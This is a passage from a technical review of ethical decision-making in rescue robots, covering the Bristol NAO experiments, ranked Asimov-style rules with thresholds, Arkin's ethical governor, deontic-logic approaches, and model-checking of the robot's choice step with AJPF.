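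The researchers deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should be chosen on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That's reasonable for deciding whom to save, but in those 14 runs the robot failed to commit to anyone, and saving one person at random is clearly better than saving nobody.

### The 2019 robot's model of a person

Bremner and colleagues ran their two NAO robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with one robot again standing in for the person. Two objects, A and B, were on the far side, and only A was dangerous. Four cameras tracked the robots 30 times a second. The stand-in walked at about 2 cm per second and the ethical robot at about 4, which gave the ethical robot more places where it could intercept.

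To predict what the person will do, the robot's simulation makes four assumptions:

- She walks in a straight line to her goal.
- Her goal is always one of the objects. The robot extends a line in her direction of travel and picks the object closest to that line.
- She doesn't know which objects are dangerous.
- She walks around obstacles she knows about, and stops if she comes within 50 cm of the robot.

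The last assumption makes a rescue possible, since the robot can intervene only by getting in her way. The second has the strange side effect that the robot treats a person who is standing still as safe, because she has no direction of travel from which to infer a goal, so someone who had merely paused in front of the robot would count as rescued.

For each option, the simulation moves the person and the robot along their predicted paths and outputs five numbers. Three are the distances already described: person to danger, robot to danger, and robot to its destination. The other two apply to interceptions and concern how likely the plan is to work. They are the time the robot would wait at the meeting point before the person arrived, because a longer wait leaves more room for timing errors, and the distance it would have to walk, because a walking NAO sometimes falls over.

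### Why a veto can't produce a rescue

If the person is heading for A and the controller proposes only walking to A or to B, an ethical governor that vetoes both leaves the robot standing still while she reaches A. The robot could help by standing in her path, but vetoing proposals cannot add that option.

The 2019 planner generates three new options when every option from the controller leaves the person within 1.5 metres of danger. The first is the earliest point on the person's predicted path that the robot can reach in time. The other two are further along the path at equal spacing. The simulation tests these as well, and the ethical layer then compares all five options using its ranked rules.

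The 2014 robot worked without a planner because its grid of destinations happened to include good places to intercept, but testing 30 of them used up the simulation budget. The researchers had to restrict the grid to one square metre around the hole and the goal, about a quarter of the arena.

The robot has many more possibilities to test if it has to plan more than one move. With *n* options per move there are *n*^*k* sequences of *k* moves, so 30 options give 900 two-move plans. Testing them all at the 2014 simulator's speed would take about 15 seconds, but the cycle lasts only half a second. Faster computers help, but each extra move multiplies the work by 30.

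The Bristol robots look only one move ahead, which can leave a "human" out of reach. Dennis and colleagues recreated the two-"human" experiment on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot couldn't tell that anyone was in danger until a "human" had moved, so it always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. In some cases the hole then lay between the robot and the second "human", so the robot couldn't reach him in a single straight move. A robot that planned further ahead might have chosen a first move that kept both within reach.

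Generating three good options takes much less computation than testing every possible one, but someone has to know in advance what a good option looks like. Here the programmers knew that the danger would be a person walking towards an object and that the remedy would be to block her path. Bremner and colleagues accept that this approach doesn't generalise well and probably doesn't find the best plans even in their own arena. They suggest Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the options tested so far to guess which others might be better. But this method needs a single overall score for each option, which they had deliberately abandoned in the 2019 design.

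The planner also cannot generate the most obvious remedy, shouting a warning, because its only options are places to walk to. Most people would shout if they saw someone heading for a hole.

### When the prediction is wrong

In the NAO trials, the simulation got the travel times wrong. The robot was supposed to be standing in the person's path when she arrived, but it reached her from the side. The interception still worked because the ethical layer ran again about once a second from the robots' real positions, updating the target point as errors appeared. The safety margin also helped, because the robot treated the person as at risk within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object, while the experiment counted her as having met danger only within 1 metre.

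Replanning works here largely because the robot and the "person" move so slowly. The "person" moves only 2 cm in the second between one plan and the next. A real person walking at one metre per second would cover a metre in that time, twice the distance at which the model assumes she will stop for the robot. She would also be walking far faster than the robot, so it could intercept her only if it were already near her path.

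Replanning also can't correct an error that repeats every cycle. If the person is heading for a door beside object A, the robot will infer each time it checks that she is going to A.

Recent work on predicting human motion sets the margin from measured errors instead of picking it by hand, usually with conformal prediction. Researchers compare a model's past forecasts with what people did and choose a radius large enough to cover, say, 99% of the errors. Each new forecast is then a region instead of a point. *CRISP* (2026) tested this approach on recordings of people working beside a robot arm. In one collision, the single-path forecast placed the worker's wrist outside the warning zone, but the wrist entered it. The prediction regions from all four methods compared in the paper showed the risk.

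*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) applied the idea to an industrial arm watched by two cameras. The standard approach assumes that a person might move at up to two metres per second in any direction, so the robot stops constantly. The new method's predicted regions were 7.6 times smaller by volume. The paper also bounded the chance of a dangerous failure at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or just under one per million hours, with 99.999% confidence. This bound holds only if future situations resemble the test data, in which one person spent 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's workspace. The software also checks for unfamiliar poses and uses its earlier forecast when it finds one.

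In a crowd, people's behaviour changes too much for a radius fixed in advance. CoCoNav, a navigation system for walking robots, updates its margin as it goes. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, have the robot compare its earlier forecasts with where pedestrians actually went, and widen the margin *q* when it has been wrong too often. The robot approves a planned path only if, at every step and for every tracked pedestrian,

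predicted gap ≥ required clearance + *q* + a small reserve

If its preferred path fails this test, it tries a set of slower or stopping manoeuvres, and if none of those passes, it brakes. Guo and colleagues prove that the share of steps on which the robot gets too close to someone is at most

δ + *r* + *b* + *n*

where δ is the error rate the designers chose, *r* shrinks towards zero over time, *b* is the share of steps on which the robot failed to track a pedestrian, and *n* is the share on which no action passed the test. Nothing limits *b* or *n*, so the guarantee could become worthless in a dense crowd. But the robot does record each time that no action passes, which is more than the Bristol simulation does when its assumptions fail.

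These three systems predict where people will go so that the robot can stay out of their way. Wider predicted regions make a robot arm more cautious, but they would make a rescuing robot more intrusive, because more passers-by would seem to be heading for danger.

### Learned world models

Programmers wrote the Bristol simulations by hand, so the robots could only foresee the kinds of harm the programmers had included. A learned world model is a neural network trained on examples to predict what will happen after an action, often as images. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a robot arm's movements. Before the arm carries out a short series of commands, the model generates low-resolution images of the predicted result. A small separate network then scores the risk, and if the score is too high, the arm backs away and tries again.

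To train that network, the researchers needed examples of things going wrong. They altered good demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip on an object while the arm was carrying it, and recorded what happened. This gave them 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them hazardous.

On a real arm with staged hazards, the check reduced hazardous runs from 43 out of 60 to 6. Without the predicted pictures, it reduced them to 13, so most of the benefit came from the trained risk network and the rest from looking ahead. In simulation, the pictures helped most with slips and falls, because a collision is often already apparent from the commands. The arm's success rate on ordinary work fell only slightly, from 75.5% to 74%. The check was less effective on four simulated tasks that the risk network hadn't trained on, where it reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%.

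This veto is impressive, but it only lets the arm pull back when it is about to cause harm. The arm has no planner to find actions that would help someone else.

Learned models can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that a model's errors carry over into safety judgements based on it, and proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as the observed prediction errors grow. A filter can also be too cautious and block safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs and found that, at one setting, a filter with its own representation of the scene blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two.

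Some newer systems try to foresee harm that the robot isn't causing. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) generated 287 short videos of accidents from hospital injury reports and asked AI models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the human answers by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second of them in 56% of videos. Although the average error is small, a person can take a full step in that time.

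In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only to decide when to step in, and used a larger one to decide what to say or do. They tested the system, ProAgent, on a Reachy Mini robot. In 20 warning cases, its timing was off by 1.26 seconds on average and it scored 0.89 out of 1 for completing the right response, compared with 4.08 seconds and 0.71 for GPT-6-Astra. On longer videos, where ProAgent was given its general responsibilities but not told what to look for, its F1 score for timing, which penalises both missed and needless interventions, was only 33%. Yang and colleagues caution that a timely response to a recorded video doesn't show that anyone would have been physically better off.

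ProAgent can choose among speech and whatever actions its devices offer, while the Bristol planner can only choose among places to walk to. But this also means that nobody can list in advance the options ProAgent will consider.

### Rescuing someone who hasn't asked

Suppose the person walking towards object A is an electrician on her way to repair it. The NAO robot's model assumes that she doesn't know about the danger, so the robot would step into her path. If she went round it, it would presumably try to block her again. A competent adult is normally entitled to take risks with her own safety, and a robot that stops her treats her like a child.

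One reply is that the robot isn't overriding anyone's choice if the person doesn't know about the danger. John Stuart Mill argued this in *On Liberty* (1859), using the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill limited the argument to cases where the harm is certain. If there is only a risk, he thought a competent adult should be warned and then left to decide. The NAO robot acts on a forecast that someone will come within 1.5 metres of a dangerous object, which seems much closer to a risk than to certain harm.

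The reply also depends on the robot being right about what the person knows. A robot could try to learn this from her behaviour. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes earlier work that treats a person's awareness of danger as a yes-or-no variable and keeps updating it from her actions. In that work the danger is a collision with the robot, which people usually try to avoid if they notice it. The electrician's awareness is harder to infer because she knows about the danger but walks straight towards it, just as someone unaware of it would.

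Defenders of the robot could also say that it does very little. It doesn't grab anyone, and a needless interruption delays the electrician by only a few seconds, while someone could die if the robot misses a rescue. This is a good argument for interrupting the electrician once, but not for doing so every time she tries to get past, and it wouldn't justify a stronger robot holding her arm or locking the door.

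The best reply is that the robot should warn the person before acting. A warning gives her information she may lack, and if she then keeps walking, the robot has much better evidence that she means to. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that interact with people, tests something similar by checking whether a warning goes to the right person, explains the risk and comes early enough for her to act on it. It also includes cases where the robot should leave people alone because they are just reading or chatting, and cases where it should respect someone's refusal of help. Yang and colleagues similarly separate permission to act from the inference that someone needs help.

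Blocking the person's path still seems right when there is no time for a warning, or when she may not be able to use one, as with a small child or a person with advanced dementia. It also seems right when someone else is in danger, because the choice then isn't hers alone. Otherwise, the robot should let an adult pass once she has heard and understood the warning. The 2019 robot can't make this distinction, because none of its five measures covers what the person knows or wants.

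## Choosing between options by ordered rules

Once the simulation has run, the 2019 robot has up to five options, each with five numbers, and chooses between them by making comparisons in a fixed order. Its predecessor used a single score, which is quick to compute and easy to tune. Bremner and colleagues gave that up, partly because it is hard for a model checker to search every case when a score can take almost any value.

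### The order of comparison

The robot compares options in pairs. It works down this list and stops at the first line that separates the two:

1. The better option leaves the person further from danger.
2. The better option leaves the robot closer to the place a person has ordered it to go.
3. The better option leaves the robot further from danger.
4. If the person is still far from danger, the better option gives the robot a longer wait at the meeting point. If the person is already close to danger, the better option has the shorter walk.

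Lines 1 to 3 are Asimov's laws in their original order. Bremner and colleagues added line 4, which is about whether an interception is likely to work and has no ethical content of its own. The agent program stores a belief about whether the person is close to danger, and this belief determines which half of line 4 applies.

An option wins only if it beats every other option. With five options, that takes at most 20 comparisons, which require far less computation than simulating five walks.

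In the trials without an order, the robot skipped line 2 and took the safest option. A destination that came from its own controller didn't count as an order.

### When an option is good enough

Applied strictly, this order would make the robot too sensitive to tiny differences. If one option left the person 4 metres from danger and another left her 4.01 metres away, the robot would choose the second without considering its orders or its own safety, and a little camera noise could reverse that choice.

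Bremner and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each of the three distances. If both options are good enough, they tie on that line and the robot moves to the next one. If only one is good enough, it wins. If neither is, the better one wins. (A formal definition in the accepted manuscript prints these comparisons in the opposite direction to its prose, which would make the robot favour options that leave people near danger. The prose is plainly right.)

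This is the same as capping each distance at its threshold *T* before comparing:

- person's distance from danger *h*: compare min(*h*, *T*), larger is better
- robot's distance from its ordered destination *o*: compare max(*o*, *T*), smaller is better
- robot's distance from danger *r*: compare min(*r*, *T*), larger is better

For example, with a threshold of 1.5 metres, distances from danger of 1.6 and 1.9 metres both count as 1.5 metres, while 1.2 metres stays as it is.

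It might seem simpler to ignore small differences, but that can send the robot round in circles. Suppose it ignored any difference under 40 cm, and had these three options:

| Option | Person to danger (m) | Robot to danger (m) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Y | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Z | 1.3 | 1.4 |

X and Y tie on the person's distance, and Y is safer for the robot, so Y beats X. Z beats Y in the same way. But X beats Z, because a 60 cm difference is too large to ignore. Every option loses to another, so none wins. Caps can't produce such a loop, because options tie only when their capped values are exactly equal. In their supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that their order is consistent, assuming that no two options share exactly the same distance or time.

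### A worked example

In an invented case loosely based on the Bristol arena, a person is walking towards A, which is dangerous, and nobody has given the robot an order. The controller proposes that the robot walk to A or B. The planner adds three meeting points on the person's path, from i1, the earliest, to i3, the closest to A.

| Option | Person to danger (m) | Robot to danger (m) | Person + 1.5 × robot |
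|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.10 |
| i1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.00 |
| i2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.25 |
| i3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.25 |

With both danger thresholds initially set at 1.5 metres, only i1 and i2 leave the person far enough away, so they tie on line 1 and the other three options lose. Line 2 doesn't apply. On line 3, both i1 and i2 leave the robot closer to A than the threshold, so i1 wins because it leaves the robot farther from A.

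If both thresholds are lowered to 1.0 metre and line 4 is switched on, all three meeting points are good enough for the person. Line 3 eliminates i3, because the robot would be only 0.7 metres from A, and leaves i1 and i2 tied. The person is still far from danger, so the choice depends on the waiting time. If i2 allows the longer wait, the robot chooses i2. The person then stops 30 cm closer to danger than she would at i1, but the interception is more likely to work.

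If only the robot's threshold changes, from 1.0 to 1.2 metres, i2 is no longer good enough on line 3, so i1 wins and the waiting time never matters. The switch happens at 1.1 metres, so near that value a few centimetres of measurement error could also change the winner. The thresholds protect the robot from noise only when its options are well above them.

The person's threshold matters even more. If it were 0.4 metres, the robot would classify her as safe when she was standing half a metre from A. The planner would never run, and the robot would walk to B without intervening. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ethics lie in its thresholds as well as its rules. They argue that clear labels let people see what each threshold does. That's true for an engineer reading the code, but someone who had approved only the ranking of the laws might not realise that the thresholds also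 needed approval.

Ties are a practical weakness. If both thresholds are 1.0 and i1 and i2 offer exactly the same wait, neither beats the other, so neither beats every other option and the program selects nothing. Two measured times will rarely match exactly, but if line 4 is off, i1 and i2 tie because of the thresholds alone. Bremner and colleagues leave exact ties to further work. Taking the first tied option on the list would be an easy fix.

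### What a weighted sum would do

Dennis and Fisher describe the earlier Bristol robots as choosing by a weighted sum. The last column of the table shows one such sum, with a weight of 1 on the person's distance from danger and 1.5 on the robot's. A robot using this sum would pick B, which keeps the robot well away from danger but leaves the person half a metre from the danger.

Nobody would deliberately count a robot's safety for more than a person's. With equal weights, i1 wins by 3.3 to 2.9, but if B were 3 metres from A instead of 2.4, B would score 3.5 and win again. In a weighted sum, enough extra safety for the robot can always outweigh danger to the person, and how much is enough depends partly on the size of the room.

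The caps, as well as the ranking, help to avoid this. If the robot capped both distances at 1.5 metres and then added them with the same bad weights, i1 would score 3.6 and B only 2.75. A designer who wanted to keep using scores could get much of the benefit by capping the distances.

The ranking can also produce extreme choices, because below the threshold any increase in the person's distance from danger outranks everything else. An option that left her 1.21 metres from danger would beat one that left her at 1.20, even if it meant ignoring her order and wrecking the robot. This is tolerable when the lower-ranked value is avoiding damage to the robot. It would be much harder to accept in a care home if safety came first and privacy second, because even a tiny gain in safety would justify any amount of filming while the resident was below the safety threshold.

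### Five trials on NAO robots

Bremner and colleagues tested the rule order in five set-ups. The first four repeated earlier experiments, this time using the new decision step with line 4 turned off.

| Trial | Person's goal | Robot's destination | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | None, stands still | A, its own goal | Walked to B |
| Obedience | None, stands still | A, by order | Walked to A and stopped half a metre short |
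| Save human | A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the person, then walked to B |
| Save human and obey | A | A, by order | Intercepted the person, then walked to A |
| Save human with extra rules | A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the person closer to A, then walked to B |

The first two make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the destination was an order. The robot avoided danger when it had no order, but walked straight towards it when ordered to. Asimov's second law requires this obedience, which is also a reason not to use his laws in a real product, since anyone could order the robot to destroy itself.

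In the third trial, the robot had three possible meeting points. One left the person too close to A. The other two were safe enough for her but put the robot within its own danger threshold, and the robot chose the one further from A, as in the worked example with thresholds of 1.5. The fourth trial added an order to walk to A. The robot stopped the person first, then walked to A.

The fifth trial is harder to interpret because it changed two things at once. Bremner and colleagues switched on line 4 and cut the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the extra rules could have an effect in the small arena. The robot chose the middle meeting point because the wait there was longer, and met the person on her path instead of reaching her from the side. The worked example suggests that both changes were necessary. With thresholds of 1.5 metres, line 3 selects i1 before waiting time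 is considered, and with thresholds of 1 metre but no line 4, i1 and i2 tie.

Each result comes from a single trial. Bremner and colleagues describe each trial as representative of several run with the same settings, but don't say how many they ran or how often the robot failed. The trials therefore show that the order can produce the right behaviour on real robots, but not how reliably it does so. None was designed to test the part of line 4 about the shorter walk.

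### Absolute limits

A ranking nearly always puts some option first, however bad the options are. If every option would injure someone, the robot picks the least harmful one and carries it out, though it would sometimes be better to refuse.

Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons checks one proposed strike at a time, in three steps, and suppresses any strike that fails a step. First, the strike must not break any prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. Second, at least one obligation must require the use of force; permission alone isn't enough. Third, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to others while still destroying the target.

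In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, but the strike could still have killed the people in the taxi.

It allowed that risk because the acceptable harm depended on the target's importance. On a scale from 1 to 5, a level 1 target justified no harm to bystanders, a level 2 target justified a little, and only a level 5 target justified a lot. A fixed order can't adjust for this, because the higher-ranked value wins until it reaches its threshold, no matter how much is at stake on the other side. GenEth, which learns its principles from ethicists' judgements, can also limit trade-offs by size. In an example from Dennis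 and Fisher, it might accept a large loss of privacy if the alternative was slightly worse for a patient's safety.

Arkin's group made up the damage figures and the scale for the demonstration. As Dennis and Fisher note, the group also assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately, a strong assumption in war.

The governor is built on the assumption that doing nothing is the safe choice. Doing nothing is usually sensible for a missile, but it is the worst option for a robot when someone is walking towards a hole. A robot could combine the two approaches by discarding any option that breaks an absolute prohibition and then ranking the rest, but its designers would have to word the prohibitions so that they didn't rule out every rescue.

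### Rankings that change with the situation

The order of importance may depend on the situation. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proposed an agent that chooses the most ethical plan available under a given policy. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, also by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes its forerunner, a program for unmanned aircraft. Both papers assume that a system's normal behaviour is already acceptable. The forerunner starts its ethical reasoning only when it has no plan left or when the current one isn't working. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, each with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate.

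Each phase of flight has its own ranking of concerns. This matters because the same movement can be more dangerous in one phase than in another. Moving ten metres to the left is harmless in the air, but on the ground it could kill someone.

In Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the agent compares two plans by first setting aside any concern that both violate. It then rejects the plan whose worst remaining violation is more serious. If the worst violations are equally serious, it rejects the plan with more violations.

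In one test case, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. From least to most serious, the concerns are damaging the aircraft itself, hitting airport equipment, hitting people and hitting a manned aircraft. The planner offers three routes:

- Turning left risks damage to the aircraft and the runway lights.
- Turning right risks damage to the aircraft and a collision with a member of staff.
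- Going straight on risks a collision with a manned aircraft.

The aircraft turns left. Going straight on involves only one violation, but it is the most serious one, and the number of violations matters only when the options' worst violations are equally serious.

The printed program for this case has the ranks backwards. The paper defines a higher number as a more serious concern, but the program gives 4 to damaging the aircraft and 1 to hitting a manned one. Under that definition, the program would send the aircraft straight on. This is probably a slip in the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But Bremner and colleagues also printed one of their definitions the wrong way round, and a reversed ranking is about the worst error such a system could have, because the system would pick the most harmful option every time.

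In the Bristol order, only line 4 depends on the situation. A policy like the aircraft's could rank privacy above convenience on an ordinary day and below almost everything else in a fire. Two concerns can also share a rank. When the aircraft is avoiding a collision, its policy ranks breaking either of two rules of the air, one about turning right and one about a 500-foot limit, as equally serious, and both as less serious than hitting anything.

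However, the policy ignores how serious a violation is. Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan violates a concern, so scratching a wing counts the same as wrecking the aircraft. The Bristol robot does better because it at least measures distances. Separate rankings also work best when situations are easy to tell apart. An aircraft is always in exactly one phase of flight, but someone at home can be cooking, upset and half dressed at once.

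Bremner and colleagues also note that the aircraft system was hypothetical and used a special-purpose programming language, whereas their own system ran on real robots.

### Duties written in logic

All of these methods judge an option by its consequences or the rules it would break, but none represents why the robot would choose it. To represent those reasons, some researchers use deontic logic, a formal logic with terms for what an agent must, may and must not do. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people.

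*Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known example, a robot that guards a prisoner of war. The prisoner attacks, and the robot must either hit back, which would satisfy its goal of self-defence, or hold back. "Akratic" describes someone who acts against their own better judgement. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), reproduces the definition, which has eight conditions. Roughly, the guard meets them if it believes that it ought to hold back, wants to hit back, knows that it can't do both, hits back because the desire overrides the belief, and later believes that it should have held back.

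Robots don't feel rage, and Bringsjord thinks they can't be persons. But he and his colleagues argue that bad engineering could produce a purely intellectual version of the problem. For example, this could happen if one team writes a self-defence module, another writes a module for handling detainees, and nobody checks them against each other. The proposed remedy is to build ethical reasoning into the robot's base software. According to Bremner and colleagues, the robot could then refuse to install modules that conflict, or override a goal that goes against a duty.

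In this logic, an obligation has four parts:

O(*a*, *t*, *φ*, *α*)

This means that at time *t*, if *φ* is true, agent *a* ought to do *α*, where *α* includes the time of the action. Other operators cover what an agent believes, knows, wants and intends. Under one rule of inference that connects them, if the robot believes *φ*, believes that it ought to do *α* when *φ* is true, and does have that obligation, then it knows that it intends to do *α*.

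These operators can express distinctions that a table of distances can't. A guard might push a prisoner away to escape, or push him just as hard as a punishment. Both pushes could leave everyone in the same place, so the Bristol order would rank them equally, while a deontic logic could permit one and forbid the other.

But rules about intentions can also lead to bad decisions. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that won't evacuate its residents during a fire. It follows the principle of double effect, which requires an action's good effects to outweigh its bad ones and forbids the agent to intend any bad effect. Keeping people safe scores 10, while turning on the lights and making people leave the house each score −1, so the total is positive. The house presumably refuses because making people leave is the means of keeping them safe, so it would have to intend an effect with a negative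 score. A house whose ordered rules put human safety first would evacuate them.

Speed is another concern. No program can settle every question in first-order logic, and Bringsjord's logic is even more expressive. His group's design therefore works in layers, starting with fast, shallow checks, then looking for a similar past case, and using the full logic only if it still has no confident answer. The top layer adds "what if" statements about things that didn't happen. A robot guard can usually wait safely while it looks for a proof that force is permissible. But if someone is two steps from a hole, a robot that can't act without a proof may find one too late to help.

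### Harm to two people at once

The Bristol order has only one line for human safety, and that line uses a single distance. When two people are in danger, the programmer has to decide what the distance measures, and the obvious definition is a poor one.

In another invented case, two people are walking towards a hole and the robot can stop only one of them. Suppose line 1 uses the distance of whoever ends up closest to danger. Whichever person the robot saves, the other falls in, so the distance is zero. If the robot does nothing, both fall in and the distance is also zero. The options therefore tie on line 1. With no orders to follow, the robot then chooses by its own safety, so it stays where it is and saves nobody.

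Counting the people who end up in danger fixes this, because saving either person leaves one in danger instead of two. The robot then saves whichever person it can reach at less risk to itself. It could also compare the worst-off person under each option and, if they tie, the next worst off, which again favours saving someone. Either method would fit into the existing order, since Bremner and colleagues allow any measure that produces a number. But if the two rescues tie on every rule, the program still selects nothing and both people fall in.

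Arkin's governor accounts for the number of people at risk directly, because it estimates how many a strike would kill. The aircraft policy does this poorly. It counts hitting five people as one violation, the same as hitting one person, unless the planner lists each person separately. If the planner does, the policy chooses the plan that endangers fewer people. The aircraft's designers ranked hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a person on the ground, presumably because an aircraft may have several people on board. This ranking roughly accounts for the number of people, but it gives the wrong answer if the aircraft carries only a pilot and there are three people on the grass.

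The robot at the RAIR Lab, Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, first looks for a way to satisfy conflicting obligations without choosing between them. If they conflict over a single medkit, for instance, it considers dividing the medkit in half, and does so if that would satisfy the obligations well enough. If it can't find such a solution, it forces itself to choose. That last step could have helped the 2014 Bristol robot in the 14 runs where it turned from one "human" to the other and reached neither in time.

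## Verifying the choice before the robot is used

The NAO trials tested the ranked rules in five situations, but a robot in daily use would meet far more than anyone could stage. Bremner and colleagues therefore also ran a model checker on the decision step. It covered every combination of inputs the step could receive when choosing between two options, and later between three.

The check covers how the robot chooses given its beliefs. It does not test whether those beliefs are true, whether the simulation's assumptions about people are accurate, how good the planner's meeting points are, or whether the robot can walk without falling over. These omissions are substantial but deliberate. The decision step is a small set of rules, so a computer can check every possible case. Tracking and walking involve continuous quantities, and engineers already have other ways to test them.

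### How the check works

The model checker is called Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, and it examines BDI agents that run in Java. The robot's decision step is written in Python, using a library called BDIPython that the team built so that roboticists could write beliefs and rules in a language they already knew. The check therefore starts with a translation:

1. A parser turns the Python agent's beliefs and rules into Java data.
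2. A Java program runs them through the same reasoning cycle as on the robot.
3. A stand-in replaces the cameras and the simulation. Whenever the agent needs a fact, such as which of two options leaves the person further from danger, the stand-in supplies one of the possible answers.
4. The agent chooses an option, and AJPF tests the choice against the property.
5. AJPF goes back to the last answer, changes it and runs the agent again from there, until it has tried every combination.

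For each pair of options and each of the three distances, the stand-in returns one of three results, which are that the first option is better, that the second is better, or that neither is. It never supplies distances in metres, because there would be too many to try. The tie-break on walking or waiting has only two possible results, as does the check for whether the person is close to danger. Two options therefore give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, counting only the tie-break that applies.

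Because of this simplification, AJPF does not check the Python code that turns two distances into "this option is better", including the thresholds. If a programmer had written that comparison backwards, the robot would prefer options that left people closer to danger, and the program would still pass verification. This is a realistic mistake, since the manuscript prints the definition of this comparison backwards. Ordinary tests would catch it easily, for instance by checking that the code rates 1.4 metres from danger as better than 1.2.

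The translation could also introduce errors. Most BDI languages have an exact mathematical definition of what each program does, but BDIPython doesn't, so nobody can prove that the Java version behaves identically. Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works directly on Python for full assurance. Agents written in GWENDOLEN, another BDI language, avoid this problem. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF can check the exact code that a GWENDOLEN agent will run. The check happens before the robot is used, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

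### The three properties

Bremner and colleagues wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws, for when a person has given the robot an order. In the table, *x* is the chosen option and *y* is any other option. H(*x*, *y*) means that *x* is better than *y* for the human's safety, O(*x*, *y*) that *x* is better for following the order, and S(*x*, *y*) that *x* is better for the robot's own safety. All three take the thresholds into account, so neither option is better if both are good enough. The sign □ means "at every point in every run".

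| Law | Property in words | Property in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety | If the robot chooses *x*, then *y* isn't better for the human | □(chosen(*x*) → ¬H(*y*, *x*)) |
| Obedience | If the robot chooses *x* although *y* follows the order better, then *x* is better for the human | □(chosen(*x*) ∧ O(*y*, *x*) → H(*x*, *y*)) |
| Self-protection | If the robot chooses *x* although *y* is safer for the robot, then *x* is better for the human or follows the order better | □(chosen(*x*) ∧ S(*y*, *x*) → H(*x*, *y*) ∨ O(*x*, *y*)) |

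In the rescue trials, for example, the robot walked towards danger to intercept the person instead of going to B, where it would have been safer. The self-protection property allows this because intercepting was better for the person.

None of these properties covers the proactive requirement. Suppose the controller proposes only A and B, both of which leave the person in danger, and the robot never calls its planner for other options. The robot can still satisfy all three properties by picking the better of the two. The missing property is that whenever every option from the controller leaves the person too close to danger, the robot eventually calls the planner. It would be easy to write because the call to the planner is already a rule in the agent program. Bremner and colleagues don't report checking this property, which is strange because proactivity is their design's main novelty.

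### Two misprinted formulas

The formulas in the table follow the paper's prose. Two of the formulas printed in the accepted manuscript don't.

The printed human-safety formula, □(chosen(*x*) → ¬H(*x*, *y*)), has the options the wrong way round. It forbids the robot from choosing an option that is better for the human, so a correct robot would violate it whenever it rescued someone. AJPF would have found a counterexample, but the team reports that the property held, so they presumably checked the right formula and misprinted it.

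The printed self-protection formula swaps H and S, which gives □(chosen(*x*) ∧ H(*y*, *x*) → O(*x*, *y*) ∨ S(*x*, *y*)). This error is harder to notice because a correct robot satisfies the formula. The formula applies only when the robot has rejected an option that is better for the human, and a robot with the human-safety property never rejects such an option. The formula therefore places no restriction on how the robot treats its own safety, and even a robot that always took the more self-destructive of two otherwise equal options would satisfy it.

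So the reported success doesn't show which version of the self-protection formula Bremner and colleagues ran. They have put the verification files in the University of Liverpool's public data catalogue.

Engineers will look for the mistake when a property is wrongly false, but they may miss one that is trivially true, because the checker reports it as "verified", just like a real result. One way to catch such errors is to run the checker on deliberately broken robots. If a robot that ignores the third law still passes, the formula is at fault. Another way is to put the formulas into ordinary language for people without formal training, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests. These readers would object to a mistaken formula such as "the robot never chooses the option that is better for the human".

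### From two options to five

Bremner and colleagues ran the checks on a four-core iMac:

| Options | Assumptions about the inputs | States searched | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not finished | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Three options form three pairs, and the stand-in has to supply an answer to every question for each pair. The same counting method gives about 315,000 combinations instead of 108. Many are impossible. For example, the answers might make *x* safer for the human than *y*, *y* safer than *z*, and *z* safer than *x*, which no real distances could produce. Ruling out such combinations made the search small enough to finish.

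Verification was also slow because AJPF examines running Java programs, which takes more computing than searching an ordinary model. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not get the usual benefit of this extra computing, because they were checking a translation rather than the robot's own code.

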